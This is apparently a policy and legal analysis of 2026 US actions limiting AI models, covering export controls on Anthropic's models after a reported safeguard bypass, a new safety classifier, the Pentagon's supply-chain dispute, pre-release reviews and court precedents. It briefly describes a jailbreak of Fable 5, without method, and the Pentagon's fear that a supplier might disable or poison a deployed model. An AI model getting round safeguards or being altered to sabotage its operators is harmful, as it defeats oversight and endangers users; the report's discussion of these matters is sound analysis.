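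Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass, which security experts do not know how to build.

The demand evidently softened. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models, judged Anthropic's changes. Both found the first changes inadequate, a US official told Axios, and Anthropic made more. The heads of various agencies then gradually gave their approval.

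The first permission came on 26 June and covered only Mythos 5, while Fable 5 still required a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, as listed in an annex. He also lifted it for those organisations' foreign employees and for Anthropic's own, and kept the right to change the list "at any time".

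So the version with fewer safeguards returned first. That sequence is reasonable if the main worry is who has the model, since officials could check each name on a short list. It also made the general public, including any health department, wait longer for the version Anthropic had built to be safer.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He wrote to Anthropic that he had done so after it agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. DW reports that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

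Anthropic announced fuller promises of its own. It will give government testers early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 went back on sale through Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but the company was still working to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms.

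The returning model had a new safety classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags, so outsiders cannot weigh those false alarms against the misuse it prevents.

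The benefit may be small, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. A persistent user might get much the same answer from Opus 4.8 unless its own safeguards block the request. In that case, the new classifier would mainly protect against someone using Amazon's technique as a first step towards abilities that only the stronger model has. A records clerk would probably not notice the change, but a programmer who maintains the health department's software would see more requests go to the weaker model.

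### Whether this was a capability limit

As worded, the order in Lutnick's letter limited access by nationality and contained no technical requirement. In principle, Anthropic could have left Fable 5 unchanged, applied for licences and supplied whichever foreigners BIS approved.

In practice, the government used the licence requirement on Fable 5 to get a change in the product. It kept the requirement in force while its testers examined Anthropic's fixes, rejected the first ones and waited for better ones. Anthropic then applied the stricter safeguard to all Fable 5 users, which makes it a capability limit. Officials had the decisive say on when the safeguard was strict enough.

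A more innocent reading is that the fix was routine. Developers often patch jailbreaks, and Anthropic would probably have patched this one without an order. None of the conditions DW lists requires the company to keep this classifier, and Anthropic intends to refine it so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. A licensing officer might similarly relax a control on a chemical exporter that had improved its warehouse locks.

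That reading works for foreign customers but is less convincing for American ones. Better locks on a warehouse do not change the chemical that domestic buyers receive, whereas the classifier made the model stricter for American customers too. Export law gives BIS no general power over what Anthropic sells to, for example, an American city for use by American staff. Anthropic explains the classifier by saying that it was working closely with the government to address the bypass. The company had little prospect of resuming sales of Fable 5 until officials were satisfied.

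The result is best described as a capability limit that the government obtained by bargaining, using an access limit as leverage. Because the capability limit is not in any regulation, nobody had a chance to comment on the extra false positives before they took effect. A customer who objects to them has no government order left to challenge, since Lutnick has withdrawn it.

This capability limit was minor and affected most users far less than the 18 days without the model. The arrangement for future models may matter more. The administration official who spoke to Axios in June expected any model at Mythos's level or above to go through the government before release. A person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". HSF Kramer concluded that negotiating may get a company better and faster results than suing. If other developers take that advice, they will settle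 most such limits in private meetings.

### Questions in Congress

Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk and the tests behind it. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had judged every model by the same standard. Other questions covered what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted and who would decide.

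One of the members' questions concerned the weakest point in the legal case. They asked whether the department had followed ECRA's procedure for identifying an emerging technology before it controlled these models and, if not, on what basis it claimed it could skip that procedure.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

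This is a fair account of how BIS uses such letters, and it supports the use of section 744.22(b). The members' question about section 4817 concerned a step that comes before any letter, so the account does not answer it.

Kessler declined to confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that CAISI carries out the government's risk assessments. Officials had tested Anthropic's models before, but Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday afternoon, which left about a day for any new testing of the bypass. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but did not say whether it finished them before the letter went out. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers later tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had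 prompted the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

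### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models.

Legion is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The letter covered those developers directly, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had verified every user's nationality. The complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that AI was advancing so fast that a company could never catch up after a suspension.

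Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction to stop the government from enforcing it in the meantime. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, the Administrative Procedure Act (which governs how federal agencies make decisions), and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA, the main statute behind US sanctions).

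The ECRA claim looked the strongest, since BIS's past guidance on hosted software favoured Legion. Legion also argued that Fable 5 fell under "informational materials", which IEEPA bars the government from using its sanctions powers to restrict. This claim was weaker because Lutnick had relied on ECRA, which has no such limit, according to Harvard Law Review.

Legion dropped the case after international access returned. The licence requirement had been withdrawn, so a judge would have had little left to set aside. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to her firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on that question or on whether section 744.22(b) can support a worldwide licence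 requirement. Lutnick has kept the option of imposing one again.

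## Limits set through contracts, release reviews and safety laws

Export law does not govern a sale by an American developer to an American city, but a government can still influence it by acting as a customer, examining models before their release, or passing a safety law that binds developers directly. Unlike a contract, which changes what one buyer gets, a law on releases can change the product for everybody.

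### What a public buyer can order

A government can get a less capable model for its own staff through a contract, without an AI law. A city health department, for example, could order a model that refuses to write exploits or discuss virology, and require the developer to give notice before changing the filters. If no developer will supply this at a reasonable price, the city can buy something else.

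Developers already make special versions of their models for government customers, mostly with fewer limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used a separate family of models, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it. The equivalent safeguards on Claude Gov only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

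In 2025, Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, so the agency could get the sensitive answers it needed through its supplier.

A contract can also restrict how the customer uses a model without changing the model itself, but the restriction then depends on the customer keeping its promise. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions and could not see what the military typed. Similarly, if a city promised to use its model only for medical summaries, the model would still answer a clerk who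 asked for something else.

A city that orders a limited version of a model gets some protection, because an attacker who steals a clerk's password gets a model that will not write an exploit. But the contract covers only what the developer delivers to the city, so the same attacker can open an ordinary account and use the full product.

If a city bought AI-generated summaries only from companies that had removed exploit writing from all their models, it would in effect be using its purchase to regulate what those companies sell to others. The condition would have nothing to do with the quality of the summaries. A large developer could easily ignore a single city, but would find it much harder to refuse the federal government. Federal agencies need legal authority for the terms they impose, and the Constitution restricts the conditions a government may attach to its benefits.

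Federal contract terms about a product usually cover only what agencies buy. Under a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", for instance, agencies may buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer can sell agencies a model that meets those standards and sell other customers a different one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the biggest contract dispute of 2026, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop the last two. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

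Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all AI services, instructing his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for them. The provision is the year's clearest federal contract term on permitted uses. It concerns what the department may do with a product, so a developer could accept it and still sell a heavily filtered model to the public.

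Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, or the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep compromised equipment out of sensitive systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the company was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with labelling it a danger.

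Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The president's order affected agencies that had no part in the dispute over weapons and surveillance. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its Claude service, and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, suspended access. The order made no exceptions based on need.

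Hegseth's instruction to contractors is an example of a buyer trying to control more than its own purchases. Under it, a company that sewed uniforms for the army would have had to stop using Claude to write its advertisements. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed the instruction and did not defend it.

### Two statutes and two courts

The formal designation rested on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from certain national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies a similar power but defines the risk differently. Challenges under the second statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in California.

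Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as referring to covert acts. A supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not acting covertly, even if the customer finds the terms intolerable.

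The evidence of danger was also thin. In a four-page memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not, and no one contradicted its evidence. Once the military has installed a model, the company cannot access it, and the model does not change by itself. An update requires replacing the whole model after the department and its contractors have tested the new one.

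The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found no reason to expect this and concluded that officials were punishing the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that they had denied it due process. An email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying that they were "very close" to a deal, supported her reasoning.

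Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, however, declined in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the Pentagon's control over its technology during a war against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered necessary and authorised by contract, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

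Much depended on the word "manipulate" in Section 4713. The section covers sabotage and malicious functions but ends with "or otherwise manipulate", where the other statute has "subvert". The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully arranging or controlling something, so the company's motive did not matter. This account comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case.

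Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. In a passage CCIA quotes, she pointed out that the majority's reading treats any contractor as a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

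Henderson's reading fits the words better, because a list that starts with sabotage and malice probably does not include ordinary contract enforcement. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. But the majority's practical concern is reasonable, because a commander whose software refuses an order in combat has the same problem whatever the supplier's motive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in Washington, makes a related argument. It accepts that a company may decline the military's business, but says the company should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

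The different wording of the two statutes explains some of the conflict between the courts, but not their disagreement about the Constitution. ABC News reports that the D.C. Circuit also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims that Lin had accepted.

Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government also appealed against Lin's March injunction (Anthropic, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under one statute, but a court has struck down its use of the other statute.

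Both courts were deciding whether the government could exclude a supplier, and neither ruling lets the Pentagon decide what Anthropic sells to a hospital or a city. The D.C. Circuit's decision still gives the government strong leverage over developers that depend on defence work, because a company that keeps a restriction the Pentagon dislikes can lose subcontracting work as well as its own contract. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue without the injunction.

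In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting its product too much, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls because the product's safeguards seemed too weak. These positions are compatible if the military should have a less restricted version than the public, which Anthropic had largely accepted when it built Claude Gov.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Unlike procurement, which affects one customer's product, a review before release can affect every customer's. The Trump administration moved towards such reviews in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to EY, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, made voluntary agreements with several leading developers on 5 May to examine their models early. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a more formal process.

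The order gave the Treasury 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities with the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. A model above the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a framework for cooperation that developers "may—but are not required to" join, in the words of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

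A developer that joins can ask whether its model is over the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", so officials may see a model well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, called the reduction a minor win for the industry but reported a general fear that the voluntary system would later become mandatory.

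The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order also gives officials no power to demand a less capable model. If a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can add safeguards, delay the release or carry on.

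This threshold is based on tested ability, unlike the one in the abandoned export rule, which was based on compute. The test is classified, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model reaches the threshold. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would not reach it.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

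### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available on 26 June 2026. Instead it released the model to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with the government. The company said officials had requested the limited release after seeing the model and the company's plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

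The government obtained the limit on access for those 12 days by request. Nothing OpenAI or Axios announced suggests officials also asked for a weaker model. A city health department would have had to wait until everyone else received the model, even if its work was harmless.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually aligned with the Democrats, thinks these events amount to licensing. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the Commerce Department had used export controls to take a rival's best models off the market. On this view, a developer deciding whether to cooperate knows what may happen if it declines. The think tank concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps gave the administration control over the standards a model must meet, who gets it first, and when the public gets it.

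The administration says it is not running such a system. It can point to the order's disclaimer and to the fact that OpenAI agreed. According to King & Spalding, the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

The disclaimer is weaker evidence than it appears, because it only prevents officials from using that section of the order to require a licence. The Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic ten days later. Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but said it built "significant institutional architecture" for reviews before release. Michael later said that export controls could keep AI companies in line, which also makes it harder to treat a request to a developer as purely voluntary.

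The largest US developers seem to have had strong reasons to wait for the government's approval in the summer of 2026, although no law required them to. OpenAI consented to a 12-day delay, but it had its own reasons to be careful with a powerful model and to stay on good terms with a large customer. Its consent therefore does not prove that every developer now needs permission.

If this is licensing, it lacks the protections that an ordinary licensing law gives applicants: public criteria, a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly favour a friendly company, or give one political party's staff early access to a model before an election. It offers these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened.

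The think tank accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. It wants Congress to set out the power to impose such restrictions in law, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

### What release laws can require

Several legislatures have written rules for developers, but most concern what a developer must find out and publish. The table compares the rules with a contract and the June order.

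| Measure | What it requires | Can officials demand less capability? | Does a customer's need count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City contract | Whatever the two sides agree | Yes, in the city's version only | Yes |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing; developers may offer early access | No | Only if it helps a customer become a trusted partner |
| EU AI Act | Testing, mitigation, incident reports, security | Yes, in serious cases | Not directly |
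| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, disclosure, incident reports | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a US bill) | Federal testing before deployment | No, but a developer that avoids testing cannot deploy | No |

The EU's AI Act goes furthest, putting extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the abandoned US export rule. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that unusual features make its model safe, so removing a dangerous ability could in principle help its case.

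The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act mostly leaves the choice of method to the developer. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives examples, such as filtering the training data, screening requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and releasing it to vetted users first. Some of these methods limit the model's capabilities, while others limit access to them.

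The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it also has stronger powers. If its evaluation of a model raises a serious and well-founded concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A developer that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to make a developer tighten a classifier or remove an ability, although the Act mentions neither.

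The Commission can also negotiate with a developer first and then make the developer's promises binding. This resembles the bargaining between Anthropic and the Commerce Department in June, except that the Commission would act under a power set out in a public law and would have to issue a formal decision that the developer could challenge in court.

These duties fall on the developer and concern the model, so a customer's harmless purpose does not directly affect them. A hospital in Lyon would get the same restricted product as everyone else unless the developer ran a trusted access programme, which the code allows. An American city might also get the restricted product, because a developer may find it simpler to sell one version in both Europe and the United States. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

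California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

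Under SB 53, California can hold a developer to the developer's own framework, but it cannot set limits on what a model may do. A company that has promised to block requests about dangerous viruses breaks the law if it stops blocking them while the promise is still in its framework. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This warns the public, but a developer under commercial pressure can still lower its standards.

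SB 53 has a limited version of the marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form outside AI models. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a competitor's model gives it too.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

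California had rejected a similar ban in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. His objection, which sounds much like the city's complaint, was that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them, regardless of whether the setting was risky or the data sensitive.

Newsom's alternative, a rule based on the setting where a model is used, would not necessarily help the health department, because medical records are highly sensitive. Such a rule can protect patients from errors and leaks in the summaries, but it cannot stop another customer from using the same model to attack the hospital.

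Either ban would have worked as a capability limit while letting the developer choose whether to weaken its model, add safeguards or hold back the release. Lawmakers in both states ended up with transparency rules, which are easier to obey and enforce but allow a developer to release a dangerous model after describing the danger accurately.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part, and fine those that did so at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a company could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still release the model. That could change if Congress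 acted on a plan for permanent oversight, which the bill would require the department to write.

The Center for American Progress mentions two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of the problems it sees in the current system. The think tank wants any final law to also cover open-weight models, which would close a gap in the administration's voluntary review.

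Anthropic drafted its own bill and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's report on the leak. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

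The draft would let the government keep a model off the market, and a developer could presumably avoid that by making the model safer. The standard for blocking a model is high. A model that made attacks on hospitals somewhat easier, month after month, might never pose an imminent catastrophe that officials could prove in court. Anthropic also has an interest in a rule that makes its products hard to block.

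Even so, under the draft, officials in June 2026 would have had to show a judge their evidence that the bypass in Fable 5 was dangerous before the model went offline. American judges usually consider the public interest before they order a company to stop doing something, so the needs of hospitals and other harmless users might have counted for more than they did in June.

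## What the US Constitution and the courts allow

No American court has decided whether the government may limit what an AI model can do. Anthropic got out of the June order by negotiating, and Legion dropped its suit after foreign access returned. Lawyers on both sides of a future case would argue from court rulings on tariffs, encryption programs, a Chinese spinning mill and TikTok.

### Whether ECRA covers hosted models

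A court would first ask whether Congress had given the Commerce Department the power it was using. Judges once generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may consider the agency's view, and Congress can still leave some decisions to an agency. Moloney (2025), in the *Administrative Law Review*, worries about what the rollback of agency power means for the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which relies on terms as broad as "national security" when it adds foreign companies to its blacklist, the Entity List.

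If judges interpret ECRA for themselves, the government would probably have trouble showing that ordinary use of a hosted model is an export, since the user never receives the model. The government's best textual argument is that the statute defines an export using the word "includes", which suggests that exports aren't limited to the cases the definition lists.

In June, Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework, which he did not think it had in the supply-chain dispute. But he thought it could justify a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to keep controlled information out of the answers.

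A developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court considered the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under IEEPA, the sanctions statute, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. Six justices held that those words do not include a power to tax. Only three of the six, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

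Parts of Roberts's opinion could help a developer. He counted it against the government that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century and that the president claimed he could change the rates at will. The June order's use of export law was also unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Roberts also refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs.

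His reasoning, however, relied heavily on Congress's exclusive constitutional power to tax, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch foreign affairs. Congress passed ECRA to keep some American technology away from some foreigners, so the doctrine would only modestly help a company fighting a limit on foreign users. It would help much more if BIS tried to use ECRA to cap the abilities of models that Americans sell to other Americans, because nothing in the statute clearly allows that. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) similarly concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law before the government could set up any approval system for AI models.

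The tariff ruling leaves the president some room to use IEEPA against foreign access to AI models, since the statute expressly lets him block or prohibit exports. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, but IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which Legion invoked, arguably covers a model and its answers. The statute also covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it would be a poor basis for controlling a sale to an American health department.

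### Getting an export order before a judge

A company that thinks BIS has misread ECRA cannot sue in the usual way. Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment for many new rules and lets judges set aside unlawful decisions. ECRA exempts BIS from nearly all of this by excluding the Act's sections on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. *Loper Bright* rested on one of those sections, so the ruling that weakened most agencies may have little effect on BIS. Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would probably have failed for the same reason.

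The remaining route for a statutory claim is ultra vires review (Latin for "beyond the powers"). The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how narrow it is. In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over forced labour, which the company denied using. Changji argued that ECRA's provision on the list refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism, while the Act mentions human rights only elsewhere.

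To win, Changji had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic, repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". He pointed to a clause that lets the commerce secretary take any other action necessary to carry out ECRA unless the law prohibits it. Nothing in ECRA prohibited listing a company over human rights, so Changji was unlikely to succeed.

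This weakens the best arguments against the June order. BIS's regulations and its past advice to cloud companies suggest that remote use is not a release of technology, but Katsas doubted that a company can get ultra vires review of an agency's failure to follow its own regulations. The stronger argument, because it rests on the statute itself, is that ECRA allows interim controls only on technologies the government has already identified as emerging or foundational. The government could still answer that the catch-all clause fills the gap, as it did for human rights.

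Katsas wrote before *Loper Bright* and partly explained the strict test by comparing it with Chevron deference, but the test has survived. In June 2025 the Supreme Court used the same football comparison in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a nuclear waste case. A developer might reply that the justices simply read IEEPA for themselves in the tariff case, although that case came through the trade court under a different statute.

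The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) does not bar constitutional claims, and the Supreme Court has long refused to assume that Congress meant to bar such claims unless it clearly said so. A company could also disobey an order and defend itself afterwards. ECRA keeps formal hearings for civil penalties, and in a criminal trial the judge would have to settle what "export" means. Few executives will risk a trial, though, because the maximum sentence for a wilful violation is 20 years in prison.

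### The encryption cases

The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and the closest precedents concern software that the government also considered dangerous. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department treated the program as a munition and told him he needed a licence. According to Mark and Scher, Bernstein told the court that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm", discuss it at conferences or post it online.

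A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The government moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, and the case, now *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, went to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. In May 1999 a panel ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority thought that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no court review. The panel limited its ruling to source code and did not hold that all software is expressive.

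That opinion is not a precedent, though people still cite it as having established that code is speech. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before they had reheard it, and the case went back to the lower court. A judge dismissed it in 2003 after government lawyers gave assurances that they would not enforce the remaining rules against what Bernstein was doing.

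The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Junger v. Daley* still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. He lost in the trial court, which thought the code was mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It also said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back to be decided under export rules that had since been relaxed.

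In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it. The government can therefore restrict some code even if courts treat it as speech.

### Weights, answers and the people who read them

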